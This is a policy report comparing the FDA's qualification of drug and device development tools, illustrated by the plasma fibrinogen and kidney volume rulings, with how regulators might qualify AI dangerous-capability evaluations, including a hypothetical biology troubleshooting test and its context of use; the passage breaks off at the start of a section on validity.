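# Qualifying AI evaluations for regulatory decisions: the precedent of the FDA's drug and device development tools

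## What does it mean to qualify a measurement tool, and why consider it for AI evaluations?

When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) qualifies a measurement tool, it publicly concludes that anyone may rely on the tool for one stated use, without justifying it again in every application. The FDA decides which medicines and medical devices companies may sell in the United States, and much of its evidence consists of measurements such as blood tests, scans, timed walks and patient questionnaires. It has run a qualification program for biomarkers, which are measured signs of what is happening in the body, since 2007, and has since added one for tools that test medical devices.

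People who build and regulate advanced AI models run tests, usually called evaluations, to find out what a model can do or tends to do. Some laws now require these tests, but regulators have settled very little about which tests are good enough for which decisions. Whether a regulator could qualify AI evaluations as the FDA qualifies medical measures depends on how the FDA's system works, and understanding that system requires some background on drug approval.

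### How a drug reaches approval

A company with a promising compound first studies it in the laboratory and in animals. Before giving it to people, the company must file an Investigational New Drug application. According to the FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, the application contains animal and toxicity data, manufacturing information, plans for the proposed studies and results from any earlier human research. FDA reviewers have 30 days to respond. They can put a study on hold, for instance if it would expose participants to unreasonable risk, but they rarely do.

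Trials before approval normally run in three phases. Phase 1 enrolls 20 to 100 people for several months, mainly to learn how much of the drug the body tolerates. Phase 2 enrolls up to several hundred patients for up to two years and provides more safety data and early evidence of the drug's effects. Phase 3 follows 300 to 3,000 patients for one to four years and is meant to show whether the drug helps them. According to the FDA's guide, about 70 percent of drugs move on after Phase 1, 33 percent after Phase 2 and 25 to 30 percent after Phase 3. At those rates, 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that start Phase 1 get through all three phases.

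The company then files a marketing application, called a New Drug Application for most drugs, with everything it has learned. According to the FDA's *Step 4*, physicians, statisticians and pharmacologists each review their part of a complete application, inspectors visit trial sites to look for fabricated or withheld data, and a senior official decides, usually within 6 to 10 months. The FDA long expected two large controlled trials. In February 2026, two of its top officials announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) that the default would be one main trial backed by other confirming evidence. *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reported that former officials objected to how the agency had developed and announced the policy. A decision based on one trial depends more on what that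 trial measured.

### What trials measure

A trial can show that a drug works only if the investigators have decided beforehand what "works" means and how to measure it. Sometimes the obvious measure is whether patients live longer. But deaths may take years to accumulate, and many diseases cause harm that death counts miss. So investigators use other measures, whose names come from a shared glossary, the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016).

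A biomarker, such as blood pressure, is a measured characteristic that indicates a normal process, a disease process or a response to treatment. It does not measure how a person feels, functions or survives. For example, a patient with high blood pressure may feel well.

A surrogate endpoint is a measure that investigators use in place of the outcome that matters to patients, because they expect it to predict that outcome. In diabetes trials, they use hemoglobin A1C, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the past few months. People take diabetes drugs to avoid the damage that high blood sugar does over the years, and the FDA accepts a fall in A1C as a stand-in for that benefit. US law recognizes two grades of surrogate. A surrogate known to predict the benefit can support ordinary approval, while one that is only "reasonably likely" to predict it can support accelerated approval,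 a faster route for serious diseases. The FDA has required companies on the faster route to run further trials after approval to check the prediction. Tumor shrinkage in certain cancers is a surrogate of the second grade, according to the FDA training module *Transcript Biomarker Terminology*.

A clinical outcome assessment (COA) measures how a patient feels, functions or survives. A familiar example is the numeric pain scale, on which patients rate the intensity of their pain. Other COAs use reports from a clinician or an observer such as a parent, or have the patient perform a set task, such as a timed 25-foot walk.

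### A ruling on the tool

Drug law calls all these measures "drug development tools", a category that also includes any other method or material the FDA decides aids drug development and review. The U.S. Code's *Qualification of drug development tools* defines qualification as a determination that people can rely on a tool, in its proposed context of use, to have "a specific interpretation and application" in drug development and review. The context of use states how the tool will be used and for what decision. If the FDA had qualified a pain questionnaire for trials in adults with arthritis, for example, reviewers would accept its scores as a sound measure of pain in any such trial, whoever made the drug.

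Qualifying a tool is different from approving a drug. An approval applies to one company's product, which the company cannot market without it. A qualification applies only to the tool, and anyone may then use that tool, including competitors of whoever requested the qualification. Qualification does not in itself make a drug easier to approve, because Congress left the standards of evidence for drugs unchanged. A company may measure pain with a qualified questionnaire and still find that its drug does not relieve pain.

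Qualification is voluntary. The FDA's *Drug Development Tool (DDT) qualification process* explains that a company may use an unqualified tool, which reviewers will then judge as part of that company's application. This product-specific acceptance is the usual way a new biomarker is accepted for regulatory use, but it covers only one application, so the next company that wants to use the same biomarker faces another review.

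Qualification is also far more open than drug review. The FDA must publish the submissions it receives, including their data, along with its written decisions and summaries of its reviews. The law still protects confidential material from companies' drug applications. Since 2019, it has also let the FDA withhold information that could affect national security if the tool may support countermeasures to security threats or pandemics. The agency must say publicly when it has done so.

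Finally, the ruling covers only one stated use. For example, investigators can measure total kidney volume to select patients for a trial whose inherited kidney disease is likely to get worse quickly. A ruling for that use would not allow a company to offer smaller kidneys as proof that its drug works. The FDA may also modify or rescind a qualification if new information undermines it.

The FDA's device center qualifies medical device development tools (MDDTs) on much the same terms. It charges no fee, and the FDA's *Medical Device Development Tools (MDDT)* assures manufacturers that reviewers will accept a qualified tool within its context of use. Qualified tools range from a questionnaire for heart-failure patients to a rubric for scoring cybersecurity weaknesses in devices.

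### Where the programs came from

The idea of qualifying measurement tools grew out of concern about the productivity of medical product development. In March 2004 the FDA launched its Critical Path Initiative with the report *Innovation or Stagnation* (2004), which argued that the science of testing medical products had fallen behind the science of discovering them, and that developers were judging new compounds with the previous century's tools. The agency cited estimates that a compound entering Phase 1 had an 8 percent chance of reaching the market, down from about 14 percent historically, and that a 10 percent improvement in predicting failures before human trials could save $100 million per drug. It called for new, publicly available tools, including biomarkers and trial endpoints. It also said it was well placed to notice which tools were missing, because it alone saw the confidential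 records of failed products across the industry.

The biomarker program followed in 2007, according to *Hurry Up and Wait*, a study of the program's timelines. *Biomarkers in Medicines Development* describes a joint pilot that the FDA and its European counterpart ran that year on a panel of biomarkers for kidney damage caused by drugs. The FDA's device center published draft guidance in November 2013 and opened a pilot to nominations on September 15, 2014. According to the FDA's *Pilot Program for Qualification of Medical Device Development Tools* (2014), the agency planned to take no more than 15 candidates because its resources were limited.

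The FDA created the drug program voluntarily. The 21st Century Cures Act, enacted on December 13, 2016, then gave it a basis in statute, with a multi-stage review and the publication duties described above. The device center finalized its own guidance in August 2017.

### What an AI evaluation consists of

An AI evaluation is an instrument in the same sense as a blood test or a pain scale. The FDA-NIH glossary divides any test into materials, a procedure for obtaining the measurement, and a method or criteria for interpreting it. An AI evaluation has similar parts.

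In a hypothetical example, a company wants to know whether its new model could carry out serious cyberattacks. It assembles 50 tasks, each a practice computer system with a hidden file to steal. A program scores each attempt by checking whether the model retrieved the file. The staff choose instructions for the model, give it hacking software, allow it ten tries at each task and let it work for several hours. They decide in advance not to release the model without extra safeguards if it solves more than 20 of the 50 tasks.

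Scoring is harder for open-ended work, where there is no file to check. Evaluators may need human experts, who are slow and expensive, or a second AI model as judge, whose biases then affect the result, as El Filali and Bedar (2026) point out in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*. Elicitation is whatever evaluators do to draw out the model's best performance. Here it consists of the instructions, software, tries and working time, but it can also include extra training. It has a rough parallel in the timed walk, where a patient who is not trying will look more disabled than they are. A model run with poor instructions or without the right software will look less capable than it is, which is the dangerous kind of error in a safety test. The figure of 20 is the threshold, the score at which some consequence follows. The company needs a threshold, or some other rule for interpreting the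 result, to make a decision based on the score.

### Reliability and validity

A test is reliable if it gives similar results when repeated under the same conditions. It is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure, which this report calls the concept of interest. A test can easily be reliable without being valid.

One common method of scoring multiple-choice questions, for example, uses the probability the model assigns to each of the letters A to D instead of asking it to write an answer. El Filali and Bedar note that this procedure is cheap, deterministic and easy to reproduce, which makes it very reliable. But they add that it can overstate performance by favoring models that happen to suit the question format. A high score might then reflect familiarity with the format more than skill at the underlying task.

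Small details of question formatting, even spacing, can make a test unreliable by shifting a model's score by a large margin, so two laboratories running nominally the same test may get different results for the same model. Tests of AI agents, which take many steps and use software, can also have faults that damage validity instead. For example, if the instructions don't say where to save a file but the scoring program looks in only one place, the test measures whether the agent happens to guess that place.

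Medical regulators make a similar distinction between analytical and clinical validation. Analytical validation establishes that a test performs well technically, including in its accuracy and precision. Clinical validation establishes that the test acceptably identifies, measures or predicts the concept of interest. These terms correspond only loosely to reliability and validity, since accuracy is more than repeatability, but the same warning applies. The FDA-NIH glossary states that good technical performance does not show that a measurement is useful.

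### Required but unspecified

AI law mostly calls for evaluations without defining what makes one adequate. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires some developers of general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but offers little guidance on which protocols qualify. El Filali and Bedar find the same pattern in the US government's voluntary framework for managing AI risk, which calls for documented tests and metrics but does not prescribe how much testing is sufficient. Their survey covers only a handful of legal and policy texts, but these come from both sides of the Atlantic, and all of them leave developers to define an adequate evaluation.

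So the company picks the tasks, decides how much effort to put into drawing out the model's capabilities, and sets the score that would count as alarming. Its own policy may tie a model's release to the result, but an outsider cannot tell from the policy whether the test deserves that much weight. A regulator who receives the result has to judge whether the test is sound and what decisions the score supports, then repeat the work for the next company's different test. FDA device reviewers were in a similar position before the MDDT program, when they assessed tools case by case in each submission.

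El Filali and Bedar think regulators have deliberately avoided detailed rules because evaluation methods change so fast that such rules would soon be out of date. That is a good reason not to write particular tests into law, but a weaker reason not to qualify tools as the FDA does, since nobody has to use a qualified tool and the agency can withdraw the qualification.

Qualification is attractive because a regulator could examine an evaluation once, in public, and tell every developer in advance which decision its results can support. Reviewers could then focus on the model they are reviewing, and scores from rival companies would be easier to compare because they came from the same test.

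The FDA's record is the first reason for doubt. *Modernizing the FDA Biomarker Qualification Program* (Friends of Cancer Research, 2026) reports that of the 61 biomarker projects that had entered the program by July 2025, only 8 had reached qualification. An AI program that moved at that pace might issue its first decisions after developers had replaced the models that prompted them.

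## How does the FDA qualify a tool, step by step?

The FDA qualifies drug development tools under section 507 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added through the 21st Century Cures Act. Whoever wants a tool qualified, known as the requestor, submits a letter of intent, then a qualification plan, then a full qualification package. The FDA's *Qualification Process for Drug Development Tools* (2020) gives targets of 3, 6 and 10 months for reviewing these submissions, or 19 months in total. The targets are not legal deadlines, and they leave out the time between submissions, which is largely up to the requestor.

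### The three submissions

The requestor submits a short letter of intent that describes the tool, the drug development need it would meet and the proposed context of use, and gives scientific reasons to expect the tool to work. The FDA then decides whether to accept the project into its program, considering the idea's scientific merit, whether the requestor has the information and resources to complete the project, and whether the tool would be practical in a clinical trial. Requestors can ask to meet FDA staff before submitting anything. In February 2026, the agency revised its instructions for letters of intent for biomarkers and its procedure for requesting these early meetings, according to the FDA's *Drug Development Tool (DDT) Qualification Programs*.

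In the qualification plan, the requestor describes the evidence it has, what is missing and how it will fill the gaps. Where needed, the plan includes complete study protocols and statistical plans, with an estimate of how long the work will take. The FDA decides whether to accept the plan and, in its reply, lists the data it will want in the final submission. The requestor therefore learns what the agency expects before paying for the studies. An accepted plan does not guarantee qualification, since the study results may not support the tool.

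In the full qualification package, the requestor submits those results along with its study protocols and reports, the computer programs behind the main analyses and the data on each participant, unless the FDA has agreed that summaries are enough. The FDA can qualify the tool as proposed, qualify it for a modified context of use that the data support, or refuse. It may move faster on a tool for a severe disease with few treatments, or one that experts have named a public health priority, and more slowly on one it considers less important.

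### Review, decision and publication

FDA staff first check every submission for completeness. If they find it incomplete or hard to understand, they tell the requestor what is wrong and recommend a revised version. The review clock starts only when they issue a memorandum declaring the submission reviewable. The FDA sets no deadline for this check because submissions vary too much in quality and complexity. A requestor could send a letter of intent in January, spend until June correcting it, and receive a decision in September, and the FDA would still have met its three-month target.

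After the check, specialists from inside and sometimes outside the agency examine the submission and make a recommendation. A committee of scientists and senior medical officers then decides, and the FDA sends the requestor a determination letter. For a letter of intent or a qualification plan, the FDA says in this letter whether it accepts the submission, and adds recommendations and requests for data that the requestor has to address in the next submission. If the FDA refuses a submission, the requestor can revise and resubmit it, but cannot move to the next stage until the FDA accepts it. In the last determination letter, the FDA says whether it has qualified the tool. If it has not, the requestor can submit an improved package.

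Along with the submissions and decisions it must publish, the FDA posts each project's stage and status. The record stays up even if the requestor abandons the project. But the posted start date is the date the full review began, so outsiders cannot tell from it how long the completeness check took.

### Changing or withdrawing a qualification

A qualification has no expiry date, and the 2020 guidance does not schedule routine re-examinations. If the original requestor wants to modify a tool without changing its context of use, for instance by changing which biomarkers make up a panel, they can start at the qualification plan. Changing the context of use requires a new letter of intent, as does any modification proposed by someone other than the original requestor. The FDA may then keep the old and new versions as separate qualifications or merge them.

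When the FDA decides on its own to modify or rescind a qualification, it intends to explain its reasons in writing, and the requestor can ask for a meeting before the change takes effect. Other companies may already be running trials that depend on the tool. The FDA would notify them, and each would have to work out with its FDA reviewers what, if anything, to do about its trial.

### The device center's version

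Section 507 does not cover medical device development tools. The device center's guidance, the FDA's *Qualification of Medical Device Development Tools* (2023), describes a voluntary program and cites no other statute as its basis. The program is therefore a policy of the center. Congress did not prescribe it, and section 507's publication duties do not apply to it.

The process has two phases. In the proposal phase, the developer describes the tool, its context of use, its advantages and limitations, and a plan for collecting evidence. The developer also proposes performance criteria, such as accuracy or consistency between sites, and says what results would satisfy them. The FDA center reviewing the proposal favors tools for serious diseases or underserved patients, tools for new technology with no established way to assess it, and tools that could help with several products. It aims to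 answer promising proposals about 90 days after receiving them. In the qualification phase, the developer submits its results and the center compares them with the criteria. The guidance sets no target time for this phase.

The center intends to qualify a tool if the developer has adequately described it and defined its context of use, the evidence is strong enough for that use, and the probable advantages outweigh the limitations. Advantages include smaller or shorter studies and less invasive measurements. Reviewers weigh these against how serious the consequences of a decision based on a wrong result would be, how likely such a decision is, and whether other evidence could reduce the risk. A tool with a known weakness might therefore qualify if later data would reveal its mistakes.

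The guidance recognizes clinical outcome assessments, biomarker tests and nonclinical assessment models. Nonclinical models, such as computer simulations, animal models and artificial tissue for testing scanners, predict or measure how a device performs without testing it on patients. *CDRH Medical Device Development Tools (MDDT) Program*, a set of slides by program director Mavadia-Shukla, adds an "other" category and lists 17 qualified tools. Seven are nonclinical models, seven are clinical outcome assessments, two are biomarker tests and one is a database of dangerous heart rhythms. The center suggests formal recognition as a standard, instead of qualification, for mature technical methods that experts already treat as a shared standard.

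For each qualified tool, the center publishes a summary of evidence and basis of qualification. The summary covers how the tool works, its context of use, the strength of the evidence, the tool's advantages and limitations, and how to contact the developer. The center leaves out proprietary information and gets the developer's written permission before publishing. The drug program publishes far more than the device program does. The FDA doesn't limit what device-tool developers may charge or dictate how much of their intellectual property they must share, so a manufacturer may have to buy a license to use a qualified tool.

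### Novel tools and the European procedure

The drug program has separate tracks for biomarkers, clinical outcome assessments and certain animal models. In 2020 the FDA opened a pilot called Innovative Science and Technology Approaches for New Drugs (ISTAND) for tools that fit none of these. Candidates include organ chips, which are small devices lined with living cells, and new digital methods of measuring patients. ISTAND projects go through the same three submissions as projects in the other tracks.

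The European Medicines Agency (EMA) qualifies tools through its scientific advice system. A working party examines the developer's evidence, asks for further analyses and drafts an opinion. The agency's committee for human medicines then releases the draft for public comment and later adopts a final version, which the agency publishes. If the evidence is not ready, the agency can instead give the developer confidential advice on its planned studies. The EMA and the FDA decide separately and can reach different conclusions from the same data, as they did with plasma fibrinogen.

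### Plasma fibrinogen: the case for smaller trials

Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) is a progressive lung disease that usually results from smoking. Many patients have exacerbations, episodes in which their symptoms suddenly get worse. A trial of a drug meant to prevent exacerbations needs participants who would have them without the drug. But according to the FDA's *Biomarkers Qualification Review for Plasma Fibrinogen*, the requestor estimated that up to 50 to 60 percent of participants in a typical trial have none.

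Fibrinogen is a blood-clotting protein whose level rises with inflammation. If patients with high levels are more likely to get worse, investigators can run a smaller trial by enrolling those patients, a strategy called enrichment. According to the COPD Foundation's *FDA Approves First COPD Biomarker*, the nonprofit created a consortium of companies, universities and government bodies in 2010 to develop such tools.

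*International Comparison of Qualification Process for Medical Product Development Tools* (Uchijima and Kano, 2024) dates the consortium's letter of intent to 2011 and the FDA's acceptance to 2012. Section 507 did not yet exist, so the consortium next consulted with an FDA review team instead of submitting a formal qualification plan. The consultation served much the same purpose. For example, the FDA recommended that the consortium check whether patients with high fibrinogen would still have it months later.

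### What the FDA made of the evidence

The consortium submitted its full package on June 27, 2013, with pooled data from five studies. The FDA relied mainly on one of them, ECLIPSE, which had followed 2,164 COPD patients for three years. Two reviewers from the device center, Dollins and Jha (2014), judged the other four to be of limited value in their memo *Fibrinogen Qualification as Biomarker for COPD exacerbation or mortality*. Those studies followed the general public or older people, not patients chosen because they had COPD. They also used a test based on how fast blood clots, while ECLIPSE measured fibrinogen directly, and nobody had run a bridging study to show how the two sets of results compared.

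The consortium proposed a cutoff of 350 milligrams per deciliter. A cutoff of 250 would have excluded less than 3 percent of ECLIPSE patients, and one of 400 would have excluded more than half. The check on stability revealed a problem with the 350 cutoff, because about 30 to 50 percent of patients with high fibrinogen at the start had low fibrinogen at a later visit.

The benefit was small. Using a model, the FDA estimated that ECLIPSE patients with a history of exacerbations had a 23 percent chance of one requiring a hospital stay within a year. The chance was 26 percent for those with fibrinogen above the cutoff. The size of such a trial depends mainly on how many of these events it will record, so enrolling only patients above the cutoff would make it about 12 percent smaller (23 divided by 26 is about 0.88). For a drug that cuts the rate of exacerbations by a fifth, the FDA calculated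 that investigators would need 2,840 patients, 372 fewer than without the fibrinogen test. Trials that count deaths would shrink by about 8 percent.

That saving applies only to enrollment, and investigators must test more patients than they enroll. In the EMA's *Qualification opinion on Plasma Fibrinogen as a Prognostic Biomarker (Drug Development Tool)* (2018), 716 of the 1,004 ECLIPSE patients with a history of exacerbations were above the cutoff. At that rate, investigators would have to test about 4,000 such patients to enroll 2,840. The extra testing may still be worthwhile, because a blood test costs much less than a year of treatment and follow-up.

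### Two rulings on the same tool

The FDA published its decision as draft guidance in July 2015, received no public comments, and issued the final version in September 2016. The COPD Foundation had already announced the qualification when the draft came out, so the process took about four or five years, depending on whether one counts the draft or the final version as the end.

The FDA's *Qualification of Biomarker Plasma Fibrinogen in Studies Examining Exacerbations and/or All-Cause Mortality* allows companies to use fibrinogen, measured at the start of a trial, to help select COPD patients at high risk of exacerbations or death. Companies should consider it alongside patients' other characteristics, and patients in exacerbation trials should have had an exacerbation in the previous year. Dollins and Jha had limited their recommendation to the test that ECLIPSE used and called for a bridging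 study before companies used any other test, but the final guidance permits any validated method.

It also leaves the cutoff open. The qualification establishes that fibrinogen is a suitable basis for choosing patients, but each company has to propose its own cutoff and discuss it with the FDA. The equivalent in the hypothetical cyberattack evaluation described earlier would be a regulator accepting the 50 tasks as a sound test but negotiating the threshold of 20 separately with each developer.

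The European ruling was narrower. The EMA's working party agreed on a draft in September 2016, the public could comment in spring 2017, and the committee adopted the opinion in April 2018. The opinion accepted fibrinogen for trials that count deaths or hospitalized exacerbations, but not for trials that also count moderate exacerbations, which patients treat with steroid pills or antibiotics. Among ECLIPSE patients with earlier exacerbations, 75.6 percent of those with high fibrinogen had another of either kind within a year, compared with 70.5 percent of those with low fibrinogen. In one scenario, raising the fibrinogen cutoff from 250 to 400 reduced the necessary trial size only from 296 patients to 284. On severity, the European ruling fits the evidence better than the FDA's, which covers all exacerbations even though the agency had estimated the reduction in trial size from hospitalized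 ones.

Uchijima and Kano list a 2021 expansion to diagnostic use as the latest step in the COPD case. They cite a journal article for it, and their text describes continuing research rather than an FDA decision. Detecting COPD is a different use from predicting which patients will get worse, so it would need a new letter of intent under the current rules.

Later findings on the qualified use are mixed. According to the review *The Emerging Biomarkers in Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease*, the SUMMIT trial confirmed the link between high fibrinogen and death but found no significant link with exacerbations or hospitalizations. In the IMPACT trial, however, patients with high fibrinogen had more moderate and severe exacerbations. The FDA may reconsider a qualification because of such findings, but its guidance does not require it to. Fibrinogen is still the only prognostic biomarker that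 both agencies formally recognize for developing COPD drugs, according to a 2026 review, *Regenerative therapeutics for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease*.

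## What is a context of use, and what would one say for an AI evaluation?

The American and European rulings on fibrinogen concerned the same protein and largely the same data, but they differed in the context of use. According to the FDA's training module *Context of Use Transcript*, a context of use has two parts. The use statement names the biomarker and its purpose in a sentence or two. The conditions for qualified use specify when the ruling holds, and can cover the kind of patient, the stage of drug development, the method of measurement and what investigators do with the result.

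Requestors write the first version of the context-of-use statement. The FDA's *Biomarker Qualification Letter of Intent (LOI) Outline of suggested Content Elements* (2026) limits the statement to 500 characters and suggests a template with a category of biomarker, an action, a target population and a type of study. The requestor adds a diagram of how investigators get from the measurement to a decision, including any cutoffs. Some statements are very narrow. One example in the FDA's *Context of Use* is a safety biomarker for detecting sudden drug-induced kidney changes in male rats, so a company could not rely on that qualification for female rats or people.

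### The kidney volume statement

Autosomal dominant polycystic kidney disease (ADPKD) is the most common inherited kidney disease. Cysts slowly enlarge the kidneys, and up to half of the people diagnosed gradually lose kidney function. If their kidneys fail, it usually happens in their mid to late 50s. Because the decline takes decades, a consortium asked the FDA to qualify kidney volume for the same purpose as fibrinogen, to enroll patients who were likely to get worse during a trial.

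In its final ruling of September 2016, *Qualification of Biomarker Total Kidney Volume in Studies for Treatment*, the FDA qualified total kidney volume as a "prognostic enrichment biomarker to select patients with ADPKD at high risk" of losing kidney function. Investigators measure the combined volume of both kidneys at the start of the trial by MRI, CT or ultrasound, following one standardized procedure throughout. They use it to decide whether to admit a patient to the trial, and can also consider the patient's age and estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of how well the kidneys filter blood. Patients must be at least 12 years old. "High risk" means a high risk of a confirmed 30 percent fall in eGFR. As with fibrinogen, the FDA set no cutoff.

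The consortium had proposed a broader statement, which Thompson (2015) reproduced in *Clinical Review of PKD Outcomes Consortium biomarker qualification submission*. It had no age limit and covered three outcomes: a 30 percent fall in eGFR, a 57 percent fall, and kidney failure requiring dialysis or a transplant. The consortium had records on 2,355 patients, but according to the FDA's *Biomarker Qualification Review for Total Kidney Volume*, the agency's reviewers analyzed only patients like those who would join a trial, excluding young children and people whose kidneys had nearly failed. That left 925 patients with usable data on the 30 percent fall, 300 of whom had such a fall. Only 12 patients within the same limits reached kidney failure in the first three years, too few for a meaningful analysis. The FDA kept the first outcome, dropped the other two and added the age limit.

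Because the statement has no cutoff, a company can stay within it and still use the tool badly. The FDA's reviewers tried a cutoff of one liter in patients aged 20 to 50 with fairly good kidney function. A trial using it would have to enroll 9 patients instead of 11 for each expected 30 percent fall, but screen about 25 instead of 13. The reviewers then combined volume, age and eGFR into a risk score and selected the top half of patients. Compared with a score that left out volume, this reduced enrollment from 8.6 to 7.8 patients per expected fall and screening from 17.2 to 15.6.

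### The same measurement as an endpoint

Thompson says the consortium ultimately wanted to qualify kidney volume as a surrogate endpoint, so that the FDA could approve a drug on evidence that it slows kidney growth. That would need a very different context-of-use statement. The FDA's example for bone density is the percentage change in hip density after 24 months, used as a surrogate endpoint for drugs for post-menopausal women at risk of fractures. Investigators would measure a change during treatment instead of a starting value, and use it to decide whether the drug works instead of whom to enroll.

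The evidence would have to change too. To justify selecting patients by kidney volume, the consortium had to show that people with larger kidneys lose function sooner, which it could do with records of patients followed over many years. If the prediction is poor, a company wastes money on screening, but its trial can still measure kidney function directly. To justify volume as an endpoint, a requestor would have to show that patients keep more kidney function when a drug slows kidney growth. Records of the disease's natural course cannot establish this, because a drug might shrink cysts without protecting the surrounding tissue. The requestor would need drug trials that measured both volume and function. A mistake could put a useless drug on the market.

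The FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* includes kidney volume as a measure that could support accelerated approval, although no approved application has yet relied on it. The agency decides case by case whether a company may use kidney volume this way.

### Why statements start narrow

The FDA's *Common Context of Use Deficiencies to Avoid* (2026) lists overly broad statements first. The agency wants one use, in one well-defined population with one disease. It also rejects biomarkers meant only to guide doctors' treatment decisions or companies' internal choices, because the program exists to support regulatory decisions.

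A broader context of use needs more evidence, which requestors often don't have. The FDA suggests that they start with a "limited" context of use and gather data to expand it as companies use the tool. Under FDA device guidance, a tool for one specific device may likewise need less data than a tool for many types of device.

This caution makes more work for users. A company planning a trial in ten-year-olds with ADPKD cannot rely on the kidney volume ruling, even if it has good reason to think that volume predicts decline at that age, and has to make the case in its own application. Friends of Cancer Research adds that companies are unsure how FDA reviewers will treat uses near the limits of a qualified context of use, and that a requestor may complete the whole process and receive a context of use that doesn't fit its plans.

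Friends of Cancer Research finds that the FDA gives requestors little guidance on how to request a wider use, and that requestors may have to repeat much of the original process. The group proposes that requestors describe likely expansions in advance, along with the evidence each would require. For instance, the kidney consortium could have named children aged 8 to 11 as a later group and agreed with the FDA on how many of them to study.

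Even with a better procedure, the data may not accumulate as the FDA hopes. Companies generate much of the relevant evidence inside their own drug programs and often do not publish it. Thompson wanted analyses of screening records from past trials to show how different volume cutoffs would affect recruitment, but an outside requestor could do them only if the companies that ran the trials shared their records.

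### The measure and the instrument

Blood pressure is a biomarker, and the inflatable cuff is an instrument for measuring it. The FDA's drug center qualifies the biomarker and tells requestors to leave the detection method out of its name, though the center still needs a reliable way to measure it. The device center qualifies a particular test, after examining the test's accuracy and the evidence for the biomarker.

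Separating the two lets instruments improve without making the underlying evidence obsolete. If hospitals adopt a better scanner, researchers need to show that it measures kidney volume accurately, but they don't have to show again that large kidneys predict decline. Friends of Cancer Research makes the same point about laboratories that replace an older genetic test with modern sequencing.

Instruments are still not interchangeable. In the FDA analysis, MRI gave more precise predictions than CT or ultrasound, so the reviewers' model treated the three methods separately. For patients scanned by more than one method, the consortium had averaged the results, but the FDA used only the MRI result.

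For an AI evaluation, the measure would be an ability, such as working out why an experiment failed. The instrument would be the questions, the scoring and the way evaluators run the model. If the questions leaked, evaluators could write new ones and run several models on both sets to check that the scores agreed. This would be like the bridging study that was missing for fibrinogen. But an ability is harder to separate from its test than a kidney's volume is from the scanner. Troubleshooting ability has no agreed unit apart from tests of it, and two reasonable sets of questions might rank the same models differently. An AI regulator might therefore do better to follow the device center and qualify a particular test, with rules for replacing its questions.

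### An illustrative statement for an AI evaluation

The statement below, including its numbers, is invented for illustration. It addresses the concern that a model with expert troubleshooting skills could help someone without expert training get past the mistakes that would otherwise stop them from making a dangerous pathogen. The test has 150 unpublished questions, each describing a laboratory procedure that went wrong. Specialists answering questions in their own fields typically get 75 right.

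> Score on expert-level biology troubleshooting questions, to decide whether a general-purpose AI model needs stronger safeguards against biological misuse before its developer first releases it to the public through its own online service.

The statement fits easily within the FDA's 500 characters. Most of the detail is in the conditions:

| Element | Condition in this illustration |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version that the developer plans to release, with no further training after the test |
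| Safeguards | Off: the developer disables its filters and supplies a variant that answers instead of refusing |
| Tools | Every tool that customers will have, such as web search or software for running code |
| Elicitation | Evaluators spend two weeks improving the instructions on separate practice questions, then run each test question ten times and count the most common answer |
| Who runs it | An outside laboratory that the regulator has approved and that keeps the questions from the developer |
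| Threshold | The model passes with 63 or fewer correct answers |
| What a pass permits | Release without the stronger safeguards, with no new argument about whether the test is sound |
| What a pass does not permit | Claims that the model is safe in general, publication of its weights, or release of a later version |

The threshold is below the specialists' 75 because a model's score depends partly on which questions happen to be in the test. For a score of 63, the 95 percent margin of error is about 12 questions either way, so 63 is the highest score whose margin stays below 75. If a model scored higher, its developer would have to add the stronger safeguards or persuade the regulator with other evidence, though the model would not necessarily be dangerous. Before adopting any threshold, the regulator would need evidence that scores on such a test predict real misuse.

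Evaluators turn the safeguards off because a model that refuses to answer would score poorly however capable it is, and because a user who got around the refusals would get its full help. But a variant that doesn't refuse differs slightly from the model customers will use, so the developer would have to show that the two perform equally well on harmless biology questions.

The statement covers only models that people use through the developer's online service. It excludes models whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are published, because anyone who downloads the weights can train the model further and remove its safeguards. This exclusion narrows the statement much as the age limit narrows the one for kidney volume.

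### Changing one element

Suppose a model with web search gets 58 questions right, and its developer releases it without the stronger safeguards. Three months later, the developer connects it to a searchable library of laboratory procedures. The model is the same, but with the library it might get 80 right. The original pass does not cover the new product, so the evaluators have to repeat the test with the library connected. They would also have to repeat it if the developer trained the model further on biology papers.

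In both cases the test remains qualified, and the developer needs only a new result. Publishing the weights would be a bigger change, because evaluators would have to train the model further themselves, as a malicious user could, and the regulator would have to decide whether the test supports that use.

Requiring a full retest after every small update could make a pass nearly worthless to a developer that changes its models often. The regulator could borrow the idea of planning changes in advance by specifying which updates need only a short recheck. That list would be hard to write, because developers cannot always tell beforehand which changes will affect a model's abilities.

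### Specifying context for a single organization

*Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) proposes a process for organizations deciding whether to adopt an AI system. The people who will use, oversee or be affected by the system first explain what matters to them. A team then turns their concerns into things it can observe, and writes a brief covering the decisions ahead, the main uncertainties and the evidence needed.

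Their example is a publicly owned rail operator considering software that ranks job applicants. Managers might ask whether the software saves staff time or creates more work, and the team would turn this into a question about productivity. The team would also describe how the software might affect hiring. For instance, recruiters short of time might simply choose the top-ranked applicants. The example illustrates the process but does not test whether it leads to better decisions.

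Like the FDA, Holmes and colleagues want evaluators to know what decision a result will inform before they choose a test. But their brief is written for one organization, and another rail operator with different hiring practices would need its own. A regulator's context of use has to work for every developer that relies on it. The brief also comes before the choice of final metrics, while the biology statement specifies both a test and a threshold.

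Holmes and colleagues also distinguish between evidence from a model's outputs and evidence that evaluators can get only by watching people use the model. The 150 biology questions provide the first kind. To find out whether novices could act on the model's answers in a laboratory, researchers would have to observe novices trying to do so.

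## How can a test be shown to measure the right thing?

A regulator would want evidence that the 150 questions in the hypothetical biology evaluation measure troubleshooting skill. The FDA has long asked for such evidence, because many clinical outcome assessments are questionnaires about pain, fatigue and other things that no device can detect.

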